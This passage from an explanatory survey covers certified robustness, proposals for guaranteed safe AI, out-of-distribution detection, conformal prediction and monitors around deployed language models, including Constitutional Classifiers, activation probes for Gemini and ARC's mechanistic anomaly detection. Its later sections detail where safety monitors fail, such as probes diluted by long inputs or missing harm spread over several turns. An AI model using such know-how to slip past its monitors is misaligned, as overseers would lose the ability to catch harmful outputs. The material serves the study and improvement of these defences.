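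The proof asks which classifier would be easiest to mislead, given what the noisy copies show. With two classes, it is one with a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the probability of the original class falls at worst to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

With p_A = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, moving the image by 0.5 reduces this probability to 61%, so the answer stays the same. The probability reaches 50% at a distance of 0.64, which is the guaranteed radius for two classes. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

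In practice, p_A has to come from a finite number of noisy copies. By the rule of three, if all of 1,000 copies get the same class, p_A is at least about 0.997 with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5 and two classes, the radius is then 1.37. Ten times as many copies would extend it only to 1.72. More noise can extend it further but also makes the image harder to recognise, as the results on ImageNet show:

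| Radius | Images classified correctly with a guarantee to that radius | Accuracy of the same classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small compared with everyday changes to an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and brightening each of them by one step out of 255 moves the image a distance of 1.5. Nobody would notice the difference, but the distance is twice the radius in the worked example. The proof therefore does not cover the brighter image, although the classifier may well handle it correctly.

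The guarantee also holds when the answer is wrong. If f classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a wolf photograph as "dog", the proof guarantees "dog" for all the nearby images as well. The table could leave out wrong answers because the test images had labels. The classifier can still calculate a radius for a new kind of photograph, but the radius is not evidence that the classifier has recognised the object.

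### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal to verify a system's effects on the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, by producing a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

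One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxic substance. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier checks that the risk from a requested sequence stays below a cautious limit. For a driverless car, the world model would have to include the road, the weather, the sensors and the behaviour of other people. It can include a set of movements a person might make rather than an exact prediction, and the car must then be safe for every movement in the set. A very broad set could make the car too cautious to be useful.

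In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a proof based on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. For example, Cruise's engineers might have proved that their taxi would make an emergency stop after every frontal collision with a pedestrian, using a world model in which the sensors always supply the person's true position. The proof would have been valid, but the San Francisco accident would still have happened. The specification can also fail. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

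They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps. The calculation is sound, but developers still have to find ε. If they estimate it from past data, the estimate has the same problem with rare and new conditions as any other test.

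Their second reply is that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need accurate knowledge of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument has some force for deliberate takeover, but not for accidents, which don't require accurate knowledge. The Uber car in Tempe killed a woman whose movements it predicted badly. A guarantee also requires more knowledge than a plan does, because it has to cover every route to harm, while a plan needs only one route that works.

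Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most persuasive reply, because outsiders can then inspect and challenge the assumptions. The assumptions may still be false, so they also want software that monitors for signs that the model is wrong and a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Developers could also approve a system for only a limited time, which keeps n small.

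In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, partly because physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules. A commenter on the essay replies that the fundamental laws governing everyday matter are known. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that must be observed.

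Software is a more promising place to start, because a program's rules are already written down. The British research agency ARIA funds a programme based on these ideas. ARIA (2025) describes extending the programme's tools from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a future in which fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work quickly and in large quantities. That would relieve the shortage of specialists who can write proofs, but people would still have to decide whether each proof establishes the right property.

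### Arguments that no general guarantee is possible

Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee, in general, that a complex AI system will meet a given target in open-ended use. Part of the argument is that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, verification is undecidable, so no procedure can always give a correct answer.

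These results concern methods that must work for every system, but a particular system can be easy to check. For example, if a classifier separates two classes by the sign of w·x + b, no change to x smaller than |w·x + b|/‖w‖ can alter its answer, and this bound is quick to calculate. The commenter on Dickson's essay likewise argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary programs if they design their own to be verifiable.

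*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states a theorem that no universal verification procedure can be at once infallible (it never errs), complete (it always gives an answer) and tractable (it runs in reasonable time). A developer can give up completeness and use only systems that pass the check, but must then reject some safe systems, perhaps including the most useful ones. Many methods for certifying image classifiers already work this way, and decline to certify some inputs that are in fact safe.

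Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. The disagreement with Dalrymple and colleagues is therefore smaller than the title suggests. Both sides agree that a guarantee depends on its specification and world model. They differ over whether an adequate world model is attainable in open, changing environments, which the theorems about computation don't settle.

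Training can include many examples of an event that is rare in use. Yao (2025) therefore goes too far in *The Alignment Trap* by arguing that safe training is contradictory because it would need abundant examples of rare disasters. Ziegler and colleagues collected thousands of examples that ordinary stories would seldom have supplied, without anyone being hurt. Their difficulty was finding the right kinds of failure.

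A more practical objection to Großmann is that approximate success may be good enough. Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfection, but answers that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and that one failure can spread if AI systems copy themselves or interact.

Whether this answer works depends on the stakes. A thousand failures among a billion daily uses hardly matter if each wastes a minute, but they are intolerable if each could be catastrophic. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe below 1% over 1,000 days of such use, the failure rate would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁴. Showing this by the rule of three would take 300 times as many failure-free trials as the system would have uses over that period. Copying and interaction can turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one, because they increase the damage that one failure can do before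 anyone corrects it.

A guarantee for a restricted setting is still useful if its limits are explicit. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate for systems of AI agents as a lower bound on reliability together with its assumptions and scope. The scope specifies the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the agents are connected. If the developer upgrades a model or the mix of tasks changes, the certificate no longer applies.

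## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and abstaining

A guarantee with explicit limits protects people only if something flags inputs outside those limits. Developers can use a detector, a program that estimates how familiar each input is. If an input seems too unfamiliar, the system abstains and either passes the case to a person or uses a safe default.

### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each input a score that should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, and raise an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test inputs pass, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. How many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches at that threshold depends on what those inputs turn out to be.

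The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a number f_k(x) for each class k and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k(x) = e^(f_k(x)) / Σ_j e^(f_j(x)).

The largest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline for better methods to beat. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. That is far too high for inputs that contain no digits, but the network was usually even more confident about real digits, so the score still separated noise from digits fairly well.

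They measured this separation by AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. For digits and noise, the AUROC was 0.90.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the class numbers. If a classifier gives two classes the numbers 10 and 5, its confidence is 99.3%, and it is the same for 6 and 1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps the overall size of the numbers, the negative energy:

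−E(x) = ln Σ_k e^(f_k(x)).

A network's negative energy is the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to raise it for familiar inputs. In one of their examples, a network's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features instead, the numbers it computes just before the class numbers. Let e(x) be the features of input x, μ_c their average for class c, and Σ a matrix that records how much they vary and how they vary together. The score is

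s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis confidence score is low if an input's features lie far from the average of even the nearest class. The distance is calculated with a covariance matrix, which adjusts for ordinary variation in the features. If the features are uncorrelated, a departure of 5 from the average adds 25 to the squared distance in a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 in a feature with a standard deviation of 5.

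A fourth method exploits the variation between retrained models. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, trained separately. Their disagreement on an input is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each copy's prediction), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

The entropy H is 0 when a prediction gives one class 100%, and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two classes. If two copies both give "cat" and "dog" 50% each, their disagreement is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, because both predictions treat the image as ambiguous. If one copy gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, their disagreement is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69.

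### A detector that misses dogs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures whether an input is new. Some measure whether the model is uncertain which known class to choose, and others measure whether its features for the input are unusual. A model can confidently assign a new kind of input to a known class and compute ordinary features for it.

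A network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified such photographs with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance identified them as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them.

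A model can also be uncertain about familiar inputs and certain about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a model may reasonably be unsure which label applies even when the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Models were also as certain about pictures of striped textures, which were new to them, as about familiar images. Across 14 models, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

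Li and colleagues found the same with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The detectors accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same task, so the model may well have answered many of its examples correctly, and accepting those would not be a mistake.

### Which features will mark the next novelty

To find out how much a better detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a detector would not normally have examples of the unfamiliar ones. On difficult sets, the classifier still could not fully separate the two. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate them better.

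Keeping only the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar inputs raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But combinations chosen for one kind of novelty made the detector worse at recognising others.

Detectors can also be underspecified, as a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues helps to show. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and novel inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that flags numbers far from 0 in either direction has an AUROC of 0.86, while one that flags only large numbers has 0.92. If the novel inputs are centred on −2 instead, the first detector still has an AUROC of 0.86, but the second falls to 0.08. Both detectors can have a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, so no test on familiar inputs can show which to prefer.

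Li and colleagues examined several proposed remedies. Larger models trained on more varied data learn more distinguishing features, but slowly. Even with the largest model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier with the unfair advantage had an AUROC below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes, and real detectors did worse.

They object that disagreement among an ensemble's copies reflects a shortage of training data. With unlimited familiar data, all copies would learn the same parameters and stop disagreeing, even on new kinds of input. In a test that varied only a network's last layer, detection did get worse as the training set grew. But the test did not include separately trained networks, which can be far from full agreement. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained on ImageNet still disagreed on half of the ObjectNet images. A more immediate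 weakness of ensembles is that every copy may learn the same unintended rule, as the CoinRun agents did.

Another remedy, outlier exposure, adds sample outliers to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this improved detection of most new classes. But it also made the network less accurate on ordinary images, and accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

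They also tried adding a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm is trained only on familiar examples, then tested on a mix that includes an unknown share of novel ones. Detection counts as learnable if, given enough training examples, some algorithm can get as close as desired to the best available rule, at a rate that holds for every case under consideration.

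If familiar and novel inputs may overlap in any way, detection is not learnable. The same input could come from either source, and the learner can't tell from familiar examples how often the other source produces it. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, if there are enough possible inputs. In ordinary classification, where the learner sees examples of every class, a finite VC dimension is normally sufficient for learning. Both impossibility results hold whether success is measured by AUROC or average loss.

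One positive result is that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images even at the small size used in CIFAR-10. Without further assumptions, any image the learner has not seen could be novel.

A more useful condition applies when the familiar data come from one of a finite list of distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each distribution on the list, a single rule can be nearly optimal both on the familiar inputs and against every kind of novel input that might appear with them. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed when familiar and novel images differ clearly in content and style, but that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

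Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability requires a fixed number of examples to be enough in every case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes this definition by also considering non-uniform learning, in which the number of examples needed can depend on the case.

This does not help if the only assumption is that familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. A counterexample to a conjecture of Fang and colleagues uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. After any finite number of familiar examples, the exception could still be any of infinitely many numbers.

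Detection becomes learnable if every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. An algorithm can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. If the size of that region also has a known limit, the same number of examples is enough in every case. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when the distribution of either familiar or novel inputs has a sufficiently smooth density.

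That number can be very large. If the familiar inputs fill a line of length 1 and τ is 0.1, five well-placed examples can cover it. If they fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, covering it takes at least 3.9 billion examples. Detectors can avoid this by measuring distance between features, which vary in fewer directions than pixels. But this works only if the features of novel inputs are far from those of familiar ones, and in the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs were not.

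Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work better in practice than the worst-case theorems imply because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. This gives developers some reason to be optimistic about detecting the kinds of novelty in the benchmarks, but not other kinds.

### Predicting errors instead of novelty

If developers know roughly which unfamiliar inputs to expect, they can test a detector on samples of them. Liu and colleagues tested detectors for a network trained on CIFAR-10, using six sets of unfamiliar images. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector based on confidence also accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones on average, while one based on energy accepted 33%. By AUROC, however, the energy detector did slightly worse on two of the six sets. Training the network further with web images as sample outliers reduced the energy detector's average to 3.3%.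 Unlike Li and colleagues, they report that such training barely changed accuracy on familiar images.

Another defence is to monitor for wrong predictions, whether or not the input is new. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for this goal in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* and warn that very good results at detecting novelty can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and points out that a model often misclassifies some of its own training data, which a novelty detector is not designed to flag.

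This goal also avoids useless alarms. If a model classifies scans from a new hospital correctly, flagging them all would waste its ability to generalise. Li and colleagues agree that many users would prefer a model that stays accurate despite mild changes rather than one that only reports them.

A model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its errors on familiar data. Hendrycks and Gimpel report that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one with probability 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.82 for film reviews. But a monitor developed on familiar errors can miss unfamiliar ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the network mislabeled every dog because "dog" was not among the options, and it had no features that could signal the mistake.

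Researchers working on camera systems that help aircraft land have taken up the idea. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) recommends monitoring whether an input lies within the range where a particular model is reliable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the internal features the model has been shown to rely on are absent. This would catch a confident prediction made without those features, but not a new object that activates them, as the dogs activated the features for cats.

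### Training models to differ

Nothing in the training of an ordinary ensemble ensures that its members rely on different cues. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network with several outputs, called heads, to give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Their method, DivDis, needs unlabelled data from the new conditions as well as labelled training data.

"Diversify and Disambiguate" illustrates its method, DivDis, with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could label these correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. DivDis trains a model with several output heads. It trains every head to label these photographs correctly, and penalises the heads if their answers on unlabelled photographs are statistically related. One head may then learn to recognise animals and another backgrounds. A single labelled photograph of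 a cow in the desert shows which head to keep.

Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer on the new photographs reveals about another's. It is 0 when the answers are independent and reaches its maximum, 0.69 for two equally common classes, both when the heads always agree and when they always disagree. Simply rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head could always give the opposite answer to another while relying on the same cue.

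In one test, every waterbird in the training photographs appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. Using labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ. On photographs of celebrities, DivDis reached only 55.0% on the hardest group. An existing method reached 81.1%, but its developers had tuned it using labels that identified the groups.

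In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) train models to differ in which changes to an image affect their answers. They calculate each model's gradient, the direction of change to the pixels that most affects its output, and penalise pairs of models whose gradients point the same or opposite ways. This penalty alone produced models that relied on a few isolated pixels, so the researchers added a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to variations found in natural images.

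They tested this on collages of four pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label. A model trained in the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four, and did no better than chance when the label depended on one of the other three. With eight models and some further training, the best model for each picture came close to the accuracy of a model trained directly on that task. On tissue images from a new hospital, the best of their models reached 82.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training.

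These results assume that someone picks the best model for each test. Teney and colleagues say that choosing a model without labelled data from the new conditions remains a problem. A small labelled sample may be enough, since accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's images (fewer than 1,000) predicted accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) study networks that keep adjusting some of their parameters during use, without any labels, to become more confident about new inputs. When an existing method was run five times on blurred images with only the seed changed, the runs reached almost the same entropy (0.241 to 0.249), but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so confidence did not indicate which runs had adapted well.

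Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of a model at once, penalise them for becoming too similar, and average their predictions. In tests that adapted one network to a single damaged image at a time, this raised average accuracy from 60.6% to 63.4%. Averaging without the penalty gave 62.2%, so more than half of the gain came from averaging alone. The averaged prediction will still rely on the wrong cue if most of the copies do.

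All three methods need data from the new conditions. DivDis can use disagreement between its heads to choose which of those inputs a person should label, and a developer could use the same disagreement to decide when the model should abstain. But if the unlabelled photographs contained no cows in the desert, nothing would train the heads to separate animals from backgrounds.

### Conformal prediction

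Conformal prediction lets a model express doubt by returning several possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the right one is among them. For a classifier, the usual procedure is:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that were not part of the training data.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right class.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and let q be the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when these n values stand in increasing order.
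4. For a new input, return every class k for which 1 − p_k(x) is at most q.

With 999 examples and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest value. If the new input comes from the same distribution, the value for its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. That value therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than q, however poor the model is, but a poor model will return a larger set of classes. A system could answer when the set contains one class and abstain otherwise.

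The 95% is again an average over inputs. Suppose the returned sets contain the right diagnosis for 99% of common cases but never for a rare condition that makes up 4% of patients. Overall coverage is 0.96 × 99%, or about 95%, so the guarantee still holds. If half of the patients at a new clinic have the rare condition, coverage there falls to 49.5%.

The average also includes the cases in which the system abstains. If half of all sets contain a single class, and all the errors are in those sets, 10% of the answers the system gives will be wrong.

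Developers can calibrate separately for each group of inputs they know about. For α = 5%, they need at least 19 labelled examples per group, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the list. They can also correct for a known change in the mix of inputs by reweighting the examples with the density ratio. Neither method covers a kind of input that nobody has identified or that is missing from the examples.

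The same ranking argument can guarantee a detector's false alarm rate on familiar inputs, but not the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches.

### Ten unfamiliar inputs in a million

Even a detector that catches most novelty can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose 10 inputs in every million are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It raises

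0.95 × 10 = 9.5 correct alarms and 0.05 × 999,990 ≈ 50,000 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 5,300 is correct. If a person spends a minute checking each alarm, finding nine or ten unfamiliar inputs takes more than 800 hours. The reviewers may also be overloaded, as Waymo's remote staff were.

AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when familiar inputs greatly outnumber unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.99.

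Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar inputs. With the same bell curves, a threshold that gives 10 false alarms per million catches fewer than two of the ten unfamiliar inputs. A second detector could check the first one's alarms. If it were equally good and made its mistakes independently, about 2,500 false alarms would remain alongside nine correct ones. But two detectors that use the same network's features are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

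Whether 50,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does after each one. Redwood Research's story filter could discard a quarter of harmless sentences because replacements were easy to generate. A car that stopped in the road on 5% of inputs would be useless and might be dangerous.

Unfamiliar inputs can also arrive together, for instance during a power cut. On 1,000 familiar inputs, the detector raises about 50 alarms, with a standard deviation of 7. If a tenth of the inputs are unfamiliar, it raises about 140. An operator could notice that increase at once, even without knowing which alarms were correct. Ten unfamiliar inputs scattered among a million would not noticeably change the count.

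## Monitors and filters around deployed language models

It is hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a general-purpose language model, because its training text touches on most subjects people write about and nobody can list its contents. Users constantly ask for things that nobody has written before, such as a limerick about yesterday's council meeting, and the model usually handles these requests by combining skills it already has. A novelty detector would either let nearly everything through or keep interrupting people using the model as intended. Novelty is also a poor guide to harm, because a request for help with a crime may closely resemble passages in the training text.

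Developers therefore mostly screen for particular harms. They add a monitor, which flags requests or answers that seem to belong to a forbidden category, or a filter, which blocks them. This task is much better defined, but it covers only the harms someone has listed. The monitor is usually a trained model too, so although its developers know how it performs on average, it can fail on unusual inputs just as the main model can.

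### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that the AI company Anthropic built for its Claude models. They start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. The researchers turn these rules into training examples:

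1. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The researchers multiply the examples by translating and rewording them, so that the same content appears in many forms.
4. They add ordinary harmless requests and answers, collected from contractors, to reduce false alarms.

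One classifier reads the request. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A single false alarm therefore ends a harmless answer, even if the next sentence would have lowered the estimate. The injury filter could try another sentence, but this system leaves the user without an answer.

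The model with classifiers refused more than 95% of new attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons in automated tests, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing an earlier prototype, and none found a method that drew out detailed answers to most of the test questions. But that prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, on which the small increase in refusals was measured.

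### A cheaper second generation

An answer such as "yes, but use twice as much" can be judged only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a version in which a language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, reads the request and the answer together. Running this classifier on all traffic took a lot of computation, so a probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's internal activity, screens everything first. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system then takes a weighted average of the scores from both.

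The researchers tried this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of it, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. They compare four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
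| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The paper's table suggests a smaller improvement, because the rebuilt first-generation design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The saving in computation is clearer, with Anthropic putting the overhead at about 1%.

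It is less certain that the final system blocks more. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-classifier design. If the rate were the same for both, testers would still have found one or none in the final system about 48% of the time.

A monitor's refusal rate also depends on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two designs so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in the public WildChat collection. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The lower rates benefited users, but a test on WildChat alone would not have predicted them or the difference between the two designs.

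### Probes and very long inputs

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers. The simplest probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and averages the results over the text:

score = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j.

Here x_j is the list for token j at one layer, w holds the weights and n is the number of tokens. The model computes these lists anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

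In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested the probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, in which the request came with large amounts of ordinary code. Programmers do submit whole codebases, so developers of deployed monitors should expect this change.

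| Classifier | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe applied to short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
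| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the input | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Dilution explains the first row. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A request of 1,000 tokens has an average of 5 by itself. Add 899,000 tokens of code and the average is

(5,000 − 899,000)/900,000 ≈ −0.99,

which is almost the same as for code alone. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can still outweigh them.

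Using only the highest scores avoids dilution but causes false alarms on long inputs. If one in 100,000 harmless tokens gets a high score by accident, the chance that a harmless input contains at least one such token is 1% for 1,000 tokens and 99.99% for 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues chose a repair between these extremes. It takes a weighted average of the scores in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a harmful passage stands out but an isolated high score counts for less. This cut the share of long harmful inputs missed to 3.0%, even though the probe was trained only on short ones. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute. The work has informed the probes Google now uses with Gemini.

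In both repairs, the researchers knew which change to prepare for. The windowed probe still missed 26% of conversations whose harmful purpose emerged over several turns, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when asked to classify them. No classifier was best on every kind of input.

Language models' own difficulty with long inputs can't explain most of the misses in the table. Kramár and colleagues note this difficulty, so it may not be surprising that probes reading the models' activity have it too. But Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 94% of the long harmful inputs when asked. The windowed probe recognised 97% from the same kind of internal activity that the averaging probe used, so the averaging probe lost information that was available to it.

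Probes are small enough that the researchers could train each design with 100 different seeds. They kept the seed that did best on a validation set, but another seed often did much better on the test set, which contained different kinds of inputs. Some of this gap is luck, since the best of 100 seeds will look good on any test. Still, D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, and here it affects the component that is supposed to catch failures.

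### The same output by a different route

A monitor might not need a list of harms if it could recognise when a model is working in an unusual way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the Alignment Research Center, a group that does theoretical work on AI safety, sets out this idea:

1. Collect trusted examples on which the model produces a certain output for an acceptable reason.
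2. Explain how the network's internal computation leads to that output on those examples.
3. When the model produces the same output on a new input, check whether the explanation still applies.
4. If it doesn't, flag the case.

In the worked example, a diamond lies in a vault, and a network predicts what the security cameras will show. In all the trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Then a thief replaces it with a perfect fake. The network correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond, so its output looks normal. But the picture now stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, rather than because an undisturbed object keeps reflecting light the same way, which was the usual explanation.

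The method separates unusual processing from unusual inputs, as a monitor for a language model must. The monitor should raise an alarm when the model handles an ordinary-looking question in a strange way, but not when it handles a new question in the usual way. In one of ARC's language-model examples, a character in a story answers a question wrongly, and the text could be identical whether the model lacks the right answer or represents the character as ignorant.

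Step 2 is a large gap in the plan because nobody can prove why a large network behaves as it does. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a looser kind of argument, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. They list properties such arguments should have and say they know of no method that has them all.

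It is also unclear which new routes should count as anomalies. For example, if guards stop the thief by a method absent from the trusted examples, the diamond stays in place for a partly new reason, but an alarm would be a mistake.

### Tests on planted behaviour

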